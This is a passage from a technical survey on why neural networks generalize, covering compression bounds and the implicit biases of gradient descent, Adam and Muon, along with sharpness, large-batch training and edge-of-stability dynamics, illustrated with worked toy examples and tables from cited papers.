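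Researchers have since extended the method to language models. This was difficult because the usual loss for text has no upper limit (a model can give the next word a probability arbitrarily close to zero) and because neighboring words are not independent examples. According to Wilson, recent work deals with both problems and gives informative bounds for models with billions of weights.

Training on more text makes the guarantee much tighter. Suppose a model with a billion weights compresses to two bits per weight, and that we could treat a trillion words of training text as independent examples. The formula would then limit the gap between training and test error in next-word prediction to less than three percentage points. But a model with a thousand times as many examples as weights is not overparameterized, so this guarantee does little to explain why overparameterized networks generalize.

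Wilson is right that benign overfitting, double descent and the success of very large models are not special to neural networks, since linear models show all three. The claim that compression bounds explain why networks generalize needs a separate argument. As Gastpar and colleagues point out, a held-out test set gives a much tighter guarantee than any of these bounds but explains nothing. A compression bound explains more than a test set does, because it identifies a property of the trained network that is enough for generalization and that networks trained on random labels lack.

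But the bound starts from a network that already compresses well. It holds whether the short description came from the architecture, the optimizer or a penalty, so we cannot use it to determine which of them was responsible. Wilson wrote a preference for simple curves into the polynomial's loss, but the networks that Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro trained in 2014 had no such explicit preference. Wilson suspects that simple solutions take up more of the space of possible weights as networks grow, but calls why larger networks are more biased toward compressible solutions "a fascinating open question".

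## What gradient descent prefers in models that can be solved

Theorists turned to models small enough to solve exactly so they could isolate the optimizer's effect on generalization. Simon and colleagues compare such models to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, which physicists study to build intuition for more complicated systems.

### One equation with three answers

Suppose a linear model with two weights has a single training example, with input (1, 2) and correct output 5. It fits the example perfectly whenever

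*w*₁ + 2*w*₂ = 5

Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this equation, and all of them have zero training loss. The pair that training reaches depends on the method, even if every method starts at or near zero.

The slope of the squared loss with respect to each weight is proportional to that weight's input, so every gradient descent step is a multiple of (1, 2) and the second weight is always twice the first. The weights satisfy the equation when they reach (1, 2).

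Sign descent ignores the size of each slope and moves every weight by the same amount. The two weights stay equal until they reach (5/3, 5/3).

The third method is gradient descent on a two-layer "diagonal" network, in which each input has its own hidden unit and the units pass on their signals unchanged. The network still computes a linear function, but the effective weight *w* of each input is the product of two weights, one per layer. If these two start equal, they stay equal, so *w* = *u*², where *u* is their shared value. The slope for *u* is proportional to *u*, so large weights grow faster than small ones. When both effective weights start tiny, they grow exponentially at first. The second grows at twice the rate of the first because its input is twice as large. If both start at 0.0001, the first has reached 0.01 by the time the second reaches 1. Training ends close to (0, 2.5).

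| Method | Final weights | Euclidean norm | Largest weight | Sum of absolute values (ℓ1 norm) | Prediction for input (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | 2.24 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Sign descent | (1.67, 1.67) | 2.36 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 5 |
| Gradient descent on a diagonal network | (0, 2.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Each method finds the solution that is smallest by a different measure, although none has a penalty in its loss. The data determine which preference is useful. The diagonal network's solution is best if only one input matters, but a single example is not enough to tell whether that is the case.

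### Minimum norms in linear regression

The argument for gradient descent works for any number of examples. As Zhang and colleagues had pointed out, training that starts from zero only adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights. Only one perfect fit is a combination of those inputs. Any other perfect fit differs from it by a vector at right angles to every training input, so it is longer. For instance, (3, 1) also solves the equation above, but it equals (1, 2) plus (2, −1), so its squared length is 5 + 5 = 10.

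Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) showed in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* that this result also holds with random batches of examples, with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, and with any step size for which training converges. When plain gradient descent starts from a nonzero point, it finds the perfect fit nearest to that point.

Gradient descent and sign descent are both forms of steepest descent, which takes the step that lowers the loss fastest for its length. Gradient descent measures length by the Euclidean norm, and sign descent measures it by the largest change in any weight. With one training example, steepest descent from zero finds the solution that is smallest by its own measure. But Gunasekar and colleagues found a problem with two examples and three weights where this fails for another measure of length, even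 when the steps are infinitely small. Sign descent's answer of (5/3, 5/3) is therefore not an instance of a general theorem about squared loss.

### Maximum margins in logistic regression

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, known as the logistic loss when there are two classes. This loss never reaches zero, so if a linear model can separate the classes, its weights grow without bound and can't settle on a minimum-norm solution. But only the direction of the weights affects the predicted class. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017), Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues worked out which direction the weights converge to.

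Label the classes −1 and +1 and multiply each input by its label, so that a positive score always means a correct answer. When the scores are large, the logistic loss is nearly the sum of e^(−*w* · *x*ₙ) over the examples. The theorem says that after *t* steps

*w*(*t*) = *ŵ* log *t* + remainder

where *ŵ* is the shortest weight vector that gives every example a score of at least 1. The remainder is bounded for almost all datasets and otherwise grows far more slowly than log *t*. The direction of *ŵ* is the one with the largest margin, and a support vector machine finds the same classifier by explicitly solving for it.

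The proof has four main steps:

1. Some direction separates the classes, and every example pushes the weights partly along that direction. The pushes cannot cancel, so training never comes to rest at finite weights. The loss falls to zero and the weights grow without limit.
2. Each example pushes with a strength of e^(−score). Once one example scores 10 and another 20, the first pushes about 22,000 times as hard. The examples with the smallest margins therefore take over.
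3. As the weights grow, their starting values and the early steps become negligible. In the limit, the weights point along a positive combination of the examples with the smallest margins. For a linear classifier, only the maximum-margin solution has this property.
4. If the smallest score is *g*, the weights grow at a rate proportional to e^(−*g*). The solution of d*g*/d*t* = e^(−*g*) grows like log *t*.

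This outline assumes that the direction converges, which the full proof establishes. The result holds for any starting point and any sufficiently small step size, but it depends on the shape of the loss. Later work by some of the same researchers showed that gradient descent does not lead to the maximum margin when the tail of the loss decays only polynomially.

With exponential-type losses, steepest descent does follow the expected rule. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that, for any measure of length, it finds the classifier with the largest margin by that measure if the steps are small enough. One case is coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time and maximizes the margin relative to the ℓ1 norm. Boosting is a form of coordinate descent, with one weight per simple classifier. This helps explain why the margins in Schapire and colleagues' experiment kept growing after the training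 error reached zero.

When these linear models have more input features than training examples, infinitely many directions can separate the classes, and many of them predict badly. Gradient descent selects the one for which margin bounds give the strongest guarantee of generalization. In *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, Vardi (2022) considers this a satisfactory explanation of why linear classifiers generalize, but doubts whether the known margin bounds are tight enough to explain how few examples real networks need.

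### What slow convergence implies

The loss falls as 1/*t*, but the distance from the maximum-margin direction falls only as 1/log *t*. Going from a thousand steps to a million makes the loss about a thousand times smaller but only halves the distance, and halving it again takes a trillion steps in total.

This means that a classifier can keep changing long after it fits the training data. Soudry and colleagues looked for the effect in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 without regularization:

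| Passes through the data | Norm of last-layer weights | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell. As the weights grow, the network becomes more confident even about the images it still gets wrong, and the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Someone who stops training when the validation loss starts to rise may therefore stop too soon. But nearly all the improvement in accuracy came in the first 400 passes. The other 3,600 lowered the error by only 0.2 percentage points, so the table is weak evidence that a slowly growing margin makes a deep network much more accurate.

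A limit that takes a trillion steps to approach is also a questionable description of a real training run. Vardi cites a partial answer by Ohad Shamir, who proved that gradient descent achieves a large enough margin on most of the examples to generalize well much earlier. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) showed that dividing each step by the size of the gradient speeds up convergence, improving the rate from 1/log *t* to (log *t*)/√*t*. Other theorists have studied the start of training instead, as in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (2026).

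### Margins in deep networks

A deep network without nonlinear activation functions still computes a linear function. If its layers are fully connected and training drives the logistic loss to zero, gradient descent again approaches the classifier with the largest Euclidean margin, and each layer's weight matrix approaches rank one.

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the theory to nonlinear networks. In a homogeneous network, multiplying all the weights by a positive number *c* multiplies the output by *c*ᴸ for some fixed *L*. A network of *L* layers with units of the form max(0, ·) has this property if it has no biases and no connections that skip layers. Let θ be the vector of all the weights, ρ its Euclidean norm, *q*ₙ the output on example *n* times that example's label (+1 or −1), and ℒ the sum of e^(−*q*ₙ) over the training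 examples. Once ℒ falls below 1, every training example is classified correctly, and the theorem shows that the "smoothed margin", log(1/ℒ)/ρᴸ, never decreases from then on under gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps.

log(1/ℒ) / ρᴸ

never decreases.

The argument is short if the steps are infinitely small, a simplification known as gradient flow. Because the network is homogeneous, the norm of the weights grows according to

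ρ · dρ/d*t* = *L* Σₙ *q*ₙ e^(−*q*ₙ) ≥ *L* · ℒ · log(1/ℒ)

The loss falls at a rate equal to the squared speed of the weights, which is at least (dρ/d*t*)². Together, these facts imply that log(1/ℒ) grows, in percentage terms, at least *L* times as fast as ρ, so the ratio of log(1/ℒ) to ρᴸ cannot fall. As the weights grow, this ratio approaches the ordinary normalized margin, which is the smallest score divided by ρᴸ.

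A margin that never falls might still stop short of the maximum. Lyu and Li proved that the weights approach the direction of a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point of the problem

minimize ‖θ‖² subject to *q*ₙ ≥ 1 for every example

A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum, much as a point of zero slope does for a smooth curve. This guarantees the maximum margin in a linear classifier, but Vardi points out that in a nonlinear network a KKT point need not be even a local optimum. The theorem also concerns the size of the weights, and it is often unclear what small weights imply about the function the network computes.

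Lyu and Li tested the prediction on convolutional networks that classified MNIST digits. The normalized margin kept growing slowly for 10,000 passes through the training data after the networks had fitted it. When Lyu and Li increased the step size as the loss fell, the loss dropped below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ and the margin grew much faster. The networks also became noticeably more robust, meaning that it took a larger change to an image to alter their answer. The margin grew even in networks with bias terms, which the theorem excludes.

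Their theorem left open whether the weights settle on a single direction. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, proved that they do, under a mild condition that rules out functions with endless oscillations. Without this condition, the weights can circle forever. In experiments, the margins of a DenseNet, a standard image network, also settled, even though its biases and skip connections make it non-homogeneous. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extends directional convergence to some non-homogeneous networks, under conditions that allow residual connections.

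Theorists can say more about the learned function when the network is very wide and has one hidden layer. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, Chizat and Bach (2020) showed that training both layers on an exponential-type loss leads to the classifier with the largest margin relative to the variation norm. For units of the form max(0, ·), this norm is the ℓ1 penalty that Neyshabur and colleagues had derived from weight decay in 2014. Chizat and Bach obtained it without weight decay, which supports the earlier conjecture by Neyshabur and colleagues that gradient descent favors small norms by itself. They also proved that such a classifier can generalize well in high dimensions if the labels depend on only a few hidden directions in the input. The theorem concerns the limit of infinite width and training time, and it gives no estimate of how long training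 would take.

### The neural tangent kernel

Most results on margins leave out the starting weights, because their influence vanishes as the number of steps goes to infinity. In a run of realistic length, the starting weights can determine what kind of model the network becomes.

If the weights stay close to their starting values *w*₀, the output is approximately

*f*(*w*, *x*) ≈ *f*(*w*₀, *x*) + (*w* − *w*₀) · ∇*f*(*w*₀, *x*)

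Here ∇*f*(*w*₀, *x*) lists how much the output for input *x* would change with each weight. The right-hand side is a linear model in the weights, and these slopes are its features. The similarity of two inputs under such a model is the neural tangent kernel,

K(*x*, *x*′) = ∇*f*(*w*₀, *x*) · ∇*f*(*w*₀, *x*′)

If the kernel hardly changes during training, the network is in the kernel regime. It then behaves like a linear model with fixed features, and gradient descent on the squared loss finds the perfect fit with the smallest-norm change from initialization. If the kernel changes substantially, the network is in the feature-learning regime, also called the rich regime.

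Theorists first found the kernel regime in networks of unlimited width. Lénaïc Chizat and others then showed that networks of any width enter it if their starting weights are large enough. The diagonal network illustrates why. Give it two copies of each weight, so that the effective weight is *w* = *u*² − *v*², and start every copy at α. The network then outputs zero before training, whatever the value of α. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, solved this model exactly for gradient flow on squared loss. If training reaches a perfect fit, it is the one that minimizes

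Q(*w*) = α² Σᵢ *q*(*w*ᵢ/α²), with *q*(*z*) = 2 − √(4 + *z*²) + *z* · arcsinh(*z*/2)

For small *z*, *q* is close to *z*²/4, so large starting weights lead to the smallest Euclidean norm. For large *z*, *q* grows only slightly faster than |*z*|, so tiny starting weights lead to the smallest ℓ1 norm. For the equation *w*₁ + 2*w*₂ = 5, the formula gives:

| Starting size α | Final effective weights | Growth of the weight *u*₂ |
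|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1.00, 2.00) | 0.5% |
| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) | 56% |
| 0.1 | (0.16, 2.42) | 16-fold |
| 0.01 | (0.02, 2.49) | 158-fold |

With α = 10, a tiny relative change in the weights is enough to fit the example, so the features stay almost fixed. With α = 0.01, the weights start near zero and have to grow to fit the example, and those on the input with the stronger signal grow faster.

The difference can be large when only a few inputs matter. If *r* of *d* inputs are relevant, the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm needs on the order of *r* log *d* examples to generalize well, while the one with the smallest Euclidean norm needs on the order of *d*. For five relevant inputs out of 10,000, this is roughly 50 examples versus 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

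Getting close to the smallest ℓ1 norm can require extremely small starting weights. In the equation above, α = 0.016 makes the first weight 1% of the second. If the equation were *w*₁ + 1.1*w*₂ = 5, the two weights would grow at nearly the same rate, and α would have to be about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ for the same ratio. Woodworth and colleagues proved that with two layers, α may have to be exponentially small in the accuracy required. With three or more, much larger starting weights are enough.

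They also showed that, in the diagonal network, gradient descent chooses the perfect fit whose weights are nearest to the starting weights only in the two extreme cases. Between those extremes, it chooses a different fit from the one that a penalty on the distance would give.

These results assume infinitely small steps. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, 2026) extended them to ordinary and stochastic gradient descent with practical step sizes, for any number of layers. Finite steps act like a slight change in the starting weights, proportional to the step size.

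### Which regime real networks are in

Width and starting scale together affect whether a network is in the kernel regime. For a network with *k* hidden units that computes a matrix product *UV*ᵀ, Woodworth and colleagues found that this depends on σ√*k*, where σ is the typical size of the product's entries before training. With 10,000 hidden units and σ = 0.1, σ√*k* is 10. A wide network can therefore be in the kernel regime even though its initial outputs are small, because many hidden units are active and partly cancel one another.

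In experiments with deep nonlinear networks, Woodworth and colleagues found that standard starting weights put the networks near the boundary between the regimes. They suggest that practitioners ended up there because smaller starting weights, though they may generalize better, make training slow, since gradient descent has no slope to follow when all the weights are zero.

Other evidence suggests that leaving the kernel regime matters. Ji and Telgarsky trained a network with 10,000 hidden units on simple data in two dimensions. Its predictions kept changing after it had classified every example correctly, and it did not end up near the maximum-margin classifier of its tangent kernel. In experiments by Novak and colleagues, tuned convolutional networks did much better than the corresponding Gaussian processes, which, like networks in the kernel regime, have fixed features. The kernel regime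 is the best-understood model of a trained nonlinear network, but it omits the changes in features that probably explain much of the success of deep learning on images.

### Matrix factorization and low rank

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro had compared neural networks to matrix factorizations with a penalty on the trace norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. In 2017, Srebro, Gunasekar and others conjectured that no penalty is needed. They proposed that, among the products *UV*ᵀ that match some measurements of an unknown matrix, gradient descent with infinitely small steps and starting weights finds the one with the smallest trace norm. The diagonal network's answer of (0, 2.5) is a special case, because the singular values of a diagonal matrix are the absolute values of its entries.

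Favoring a small trace norm helps fill in a matrix's missing entries. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank 5, choosing the matrix with the smallest trace norm that matches the known entries can recover the whole matrix from about 20,000 of them, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the kernel regime, gradient descent leaves the missing entries near zero, so it needs almost all of the million entries. In the experiments of Woodworth and colleagues, gradient descent from small starting weights reached nearly the smallest trace norm.

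Yuanzhi Li and co-authors proved the conjecture in 2017 for measurements that roughly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix. But in 2020, Noam Razin and Nadav Cohen found a small example in which gradient descent does not minimize any norm. Suppose three entries of a 2 × 2 matrix are known:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | unknown | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 |

Setting the unknown entry to 0 gives the smallest trace norm, 2. Suppose the starting matrix has a positive determinant. With suitably balanced starting weights, gradient flow never changes the determinant's sign. As training brings the two known 1s into place, the product of the other two entries must therefore stay above 1. When the lower-right entry has fallen to 0.01, the unknown entry must be more than 100. As the loss approaches zero, the unknown entry grows without limit, and so does every norm of the matrix.

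Meanwhile, one singular value becomes tiny compared with the other, so the matrix approaches rank one. This suggests a different description of the bias, that gradient descent prefers low rank. The two descriptions often agree, since low-rank matrices that match the data tend to have small trace norms, but here they conflict, and gradient descent favors low rank over a small norm. This one small example is enough to show that no norm can describe the bias of matrix factorization in every case.

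### Adam and Muon

Practitioners usually train large networks with algorithms other than plain gradient descent. Adam, the most common, divides a running average of each weight's slope by an estimate of the slope's typical size, so that all weights move at similar speeds. In the one-equation example, the second slope is always twice the first. Ignoring a small constant that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero, the division cancels this difference exactly, and Adam reaches the same answer as sign descent, (5/3, 5/3).

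In classification, Soudry and colleagues found that Adam separated a small dataset perfectly but did not approach the largest Euclidean margin, even after two million passes. For AdaGrad, an earlier method of the same family, Gunasekar and colleagues showed that the final direction can depend on the starting weights and the step size. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) showed that a linear classifier trained with Adam approaches the largest margin relative to its largest weight, provided the steps shrink suitably and the added constant is negligible. A companion result for AdamW, which combines Adam with weight decay, showed that if training converges, the decay caps the size of each weight.

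A preference for spreading the solution over many weights is sometimes better than a preference for few or small ones. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compared gradient descent and Adam on small nonlinear networks trained to separate artificial clusters of points. Gradient descent tended to find a nearly straight boundary, whereas Adam found a curved one closer to the best possible.

Muon, a more recent alternative to Adam, treats the weights of a layer as a matrix. In its idealized form, it replaces all the nonzero singular values of the gradient with 1. If *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the diagonal entries of a 2 × 2 matrix, Muon therefore moves both by the same amount and again reaches (5/3, 5/3). This is the solution with the smallest spectral norm, which is the largest singular value of the matrix. In 2025, Fan and colleagues proved the corresponding result for linear classifiers, that idealized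 Muon maximizes the margin relative to the spectral norm.

That theorem does not determine how well the classifier predicts, because several classifiers can share the largest spectral margin. In *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent*, Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi (2026) worked out which of them results from training in an artificial task. Each input was a matrix containing a signal common to its class and a "shortcut" unique to that example. Some training labels were wrong, and the classifier could fit those labels only by using the shortcuts.

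The better algorithm depended on how the shortcuts were arranged. When they all shared a direction, idealized Muon predicted almost perfectly in a simulation with 100 examples, while gradient descent did little better than guessing. When the shortcuts pointed in many random directions, gradient descent did much better. Braun and colleagues also proved that a single step of idealized Muon can fit all the training labels and generalize well, and that further training can make the classifier worse. In this case, the classifier reached in the limit is worse than the one a practitioner would get by stopping early. Their model is linear and omits the momentum and random batches that Muon uses in practice.

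### Regression with a single nonlinear unit

In regression, the simple rule for linear models fails with even one nonlinear unit. A unit of the form max(0, ·) outputs zero for some inputs, and those examples then have no influence on its weights. In 2021, Vardi and Shamir used a problem with three examples in three dimensions to show that, in the worst case, no fixed measure of size can predict which perfect fit gradient descent will choose. They also proved that a single unit never moves more than twice as far from its starting weights as it must to fit the data. But if the inputs are all at right angles to one another, Boursier and others showed in 2022, training finds exactly the smallest perfect fit.

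Inputs with many random features are nearly at right angles. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, showed that in this case networks with one or two such units end up close to the fit with the smallest Euclidean norm, but not exactly at it. The gap is on the order of

√(number of examples / total variance of the features)

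With 100 examples and a million features of variance 1, it is about 0.01. The unit soon stops switching on and off for individual examples and then behaves like a linear model trained on only some of the data.

The theorem allows any labels whose sizes lie within fixed limits, and it covers gradient descent with small but finite steps. But it requires the effective number of features to exceed a large constant times the square of the number of examples. CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, would need more than 2.5 billion features, whereas each image consists of 3,072 numbers.

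## Flat minima, step size and gradient noise

Most exact results about gradient descent assume tiny steps and gradients computed from all the training data. Practitioners instead take large steps and estimate the gradients from small random batches. Many researchers have suspected that this steers training toward flat minima, where the loss stays low when the weights change a little. The idea that flat minima generalize well is older and came from the coding arguments of the early 1990s.

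### Flat minima need fewer bits

Hinton and van Camp had shown that a weight costs fewer bits if its exact value hardly matters. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, built a training method on this idea that did not require a prior for the weights. They looked for a large box in weight space, centered on the trained weights, inside which the network's outputs barely change. If weight *i* can move by δᵢ in either direction, each doubling of δᵢ saves one bit. Up to a constant, the whole network takes

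bits = −Σᵢ log₂ δᵢ

The method minimizes the training error plus a multiple of an approximation to this number. For a network with a single output *o*, the penalty is, up to a constant, the sum of log |∂*o*/∂*w*ᵢ| over the weights. Each logarithm falls without limit as the derivative approaches zero, so the penalty strongly rewards making the output insensitive to a weight.

In one test, the class of each point depended only on its horizontal coordinate, and the data were so noisy that no classifier could get below 9.27% error. After training on 200 points, ten ordinary networks averaged 1.2 percentage points above that limit, while ten trained with the new method averaged less than 0.1 above it. The method switched off all but one of the 20 hidden units and disconnected the irrelevant input.

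The other main tests were forecasts of the German stock index. The score was the sum of the index changes whose direction the network predicted correctly, minus the sum of those it got wrong, as a percentage of the sum of all changes.

| Data | Ordinary training | Hassibi and Stork's pruning | Weight decay | Flat minimum search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 37.8 | 41.7 | 43.5 | 43.6 |
| Monthly | 41.6 | 40.4 | 40.8 | 44.4 |
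| Weekly | 8.1 | 10.7 | 13.0 | 21.3 |

Only the weekly result shows a large advantage, and all three tests concern one index. The experiments also don't test whether ordinary training finds flat minima. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber wrote that plain gradient descent instead moves away from flat regions.

### Large batches and sharp minima

Two decades later, other researchers proposed that the noise in stochastic gradient descent leads it to flat minima without any penalty. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of 10% of the training set, until the loss stopped improving. They measured sharpness by searching a tiny box around the final weights for the largest rise in the loss. Each weight *w* could move by up to 0.001 · (|*w*| + 1).

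| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, speech | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 29 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 30 | 259 |
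| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 13 | 421 |

Training accuracy was high in every case, and test accuracy did not peak and then decline, so early stopping would not have helped the large-batch networks. Keskar and colleagues suggested that noisy steps throw the weights out of narrow valleys but not wide ones, and that large-batch steps have too little noise to do this.

The table shows only a correlation between sharpness and accuracy loss, both of which result from batch size, and a larger increase in sharpness does not always mean a larger loss. The MNIST network became about 170 times sharper and lost 0.2 points of accuracy, while the shallow CIFAR-100 network became nine times sharper and lost three points. Keskar and colleagues also found that data augmentation and some other remedies narrowed the accuracy gap but left the large-batch minima relatively sharp.

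Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry showed in *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) that large batches do not inevitably cause the gap. They first raised the step size in proportion to the square root of the batch size, to keep the random part of each update the same size. They then changed batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal signals using averages over the batch, to use groups of 128 examples instead. Finally, they trained the large-batch network for as many updates as the small-batch one had received, because for the same number of passes through the data, batches of 4,096 give only 1/32 as many updates as batches of 128.

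| Network and data | Small batch | Large batch | Larger steps | And grouped normalization | And equal updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual, CIFAR-10 | 92.8% | 86.1% | 89.3% | 90.5% | 93.1% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 92.3% | 84.1% | 88.6% | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 61.3% | 51.5% | 57.4% | 57.5% | 63.2% |
| Wide residual, CIFAR-100 | 73.7% | 68.2% | 69.1% | 71.2% | 73.6% |

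Keskar and colleagues had trained until the loss stopped improving, but Hoffer and colleagues found that many more updates at a high step size helped even after the validation error had stopped changing. The benefit appeared when they later lowered the step size. They also observed that the weights' distance from their starting point grew with the logarithm of the number of updates, as in a random walk over rugged terrain. In this picture, the weights need many updates to reach distant, wide valleys.

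Training for the same number of updates with 32 times as many examples in each would make large batches pointless in practice. But according to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), other researchers trained on ImageNet with batches of up to 8,192 examples without losing accuracy. They raised the step size in proportion to the batch size, increasing it gradually to that level. These results refute the claim that large batches must generalize worse, but they don't show whether noise helps, because larger steps restore much of the noise that larger batches remove.

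### The same function at any sharpness

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, raised a more basic objection. A small example is a network with one linear hidden unit, which outputs *u* · *v* · *x*. If the only training example has input 1 and correct output 1, the loss is

½(*uv* − 1)²

The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both fit perfectly, and both make the network return its input. From here on, "sharpness" means the largest curvature of the training loss in any direction, which is the top eigenvalue of its Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives). At a perfect fit in this example, sharpness equals *u*² + *v*², which is 2 for the first pair and 100.01 for the second.

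Dinh and colleagues proved that the same rescaling works in networks whose units compute max(0, x), so almost any minimum has arbitrarily sharp equivalents that make identical predictions. The volume of the surrounding low-loss region can't distinguish between minima either, because the region can extend without limit along the curve of equivalent weights, which makes its volume infinite for every minimum.

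Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's boxes are finite, but they can fail in a similar way. Suppose a max(0, ·) unit has 100 incoming weights and one outgoing weight. Doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing one lets each incoming weight vary twice as much, so the formula saves 99 bits although the function is the same. (Their own experiments used units with a bounded output, for which this rescaling does not work.)

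A full description length has to depend on the size of a weight as well as its precision. With Hinton and van Camp's method and a Gaussian prior of standard deviation 1, moving the weights from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) adds about 49 nats to the description length through their size alone. Measuring sharpness relative to the size of the weights also helps, because changing one weight by 1% changes the output by 1% at either setting.

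Raw sharpness cannot be what makes a network generalize badly, since one can change it at will without changing any of the network's predictions. The objection doesn't contradict the measurements by Keskar and colleagues, though, because it doesn't show that training ever reaches these artificially sharp copies.

### How step size selects a solution

The same example shows how large steps favor flat minima. Near a minimum with sharpness *S*, the loss along the steepest direction is about ½*Sz*², where *z* is the distance from the minimum. Gradient descent with step size η then gives

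*z*(*t* + 1) = (1 − η*S*) · *z*(*t*)

If *S* is larger than 2/η, the factor is below −1, so the weights jump back and forth across the minimum, farther each time. Gradient descent therefore cannot settle there. With η = 0.1, the limit is 20, which rules out the minimum at (10, 0.1) but not the one at (1, 1).

To see where the weights go instead, let *e* = *uv* − 1 be the error and *D* = *u*² − *v*² the imbalance between the weights. One step subtracts η*ev* from *u* and η*eu* from *v*. The terms proportional to η cancel in *D*, which leaves exactly

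new *D* = (1 − η²*e*²) · old *D*

With infinitely small steps, the imbalance never changes. With finite steps, every error reduces it, provided the errors are not too large. The sharpness at a perfect fit is √(*D*² + 4), so less imbalance means a flatter minimum. Suppose training starts at (5, 0.21), close to a perfect fit with a sharpness of about 25, and η is 0.1:

| Step | *u* | *v* | Error | *u*² + *v*² |
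|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 25.0 |
| 6 | 5.00 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 25.1 |
| 12 | 4.49 | 1.13 | 4.09 | 21.5 |
| 15 | 3.58 | 0.03 | −0.90 | 12.8 |
| 18 | 3.57 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 12.8 |

The error grows about eightyfold, the large errors halve the imbalance, and the weights then settle at a minimum with a sharpness of 12.8. In 2020 Aitor Lewkowycz and others saw the same behavior in neural networks that began training above the limit, and called it a catapult. But if training starts very near (10, 0.1) with the same step size, the weights diverge.

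### The edge of stability

Real networks usually start well below the limit. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) tracked the sharpness during training, using the full training set at every step so that there was no noise. While the sharpness was below 2/η, it almost always kept rising, a pattern they called progressive sharpening. Once it reached 2/η, it hovered at or just above that value for most of the remaining training. The loss then went up and down over short periods but kept falling over long ones.

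In one run on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01, the sharpness climbed to 200. The weights then began to jump back and forth along the steepest direction, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked before continuing to fall. In another run, the step size was lowered from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and leveled off near 300. The researchers found the same pattern in fully connected and convolutional networks and in a small language model. With momentum, the sharpness leveled off at a different limit, which matched the one stability theory predicts for that method.

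Avoiding this regime would make training very slow. Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG network, a standard design for images, with nearly infinitesimal steps, and its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying below the limit throughout would take at least 16,622 steps, whereas training with a step size of 0.16 took 329.

In this setting, ordinary training moves toward sharper regions until the step size prevents further sharpening. This progressive sharpening is consistent with Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's remark that gradient descent moves away from flat regions.

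With random batches, the sharpness does not settle at a predictable value, but larger steps and smaller batches still keep it lower. This fits the measurements by Keskar and colleagues, although they used a different measure of sharpness and a different optimizer.

### Why training does not diverge

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained why the jumps do not grow forever. Picture a valley whose floor runs along *y* and whose walls have a curvature *S*(*y*) that varies along the floor:

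loss = *f*(*y*) + ½ *S*(*y*) *x*²

The slope along the floor is *f*′(*y*) + ½*x*²*S*′(*y*). The second term is negligible while *x* is small, but when the weights jump between the walls, it pushes *y* toward the part of the valley where the walls are less steep. This gives a cycle of four stages:

1. The loss pulls *y* along the floor toward steeper walls, and the sharpness rises past 2/η.
2. The jumps in *x* grow. With η = 0.01 and a sharpness of 202, they double about every 35 steps.
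3. Once *x*² is large enough, the second term outweighs the first and the sharpness falls.
4. When it drops below 2/η, the jumps shrink and the cycle begins again.

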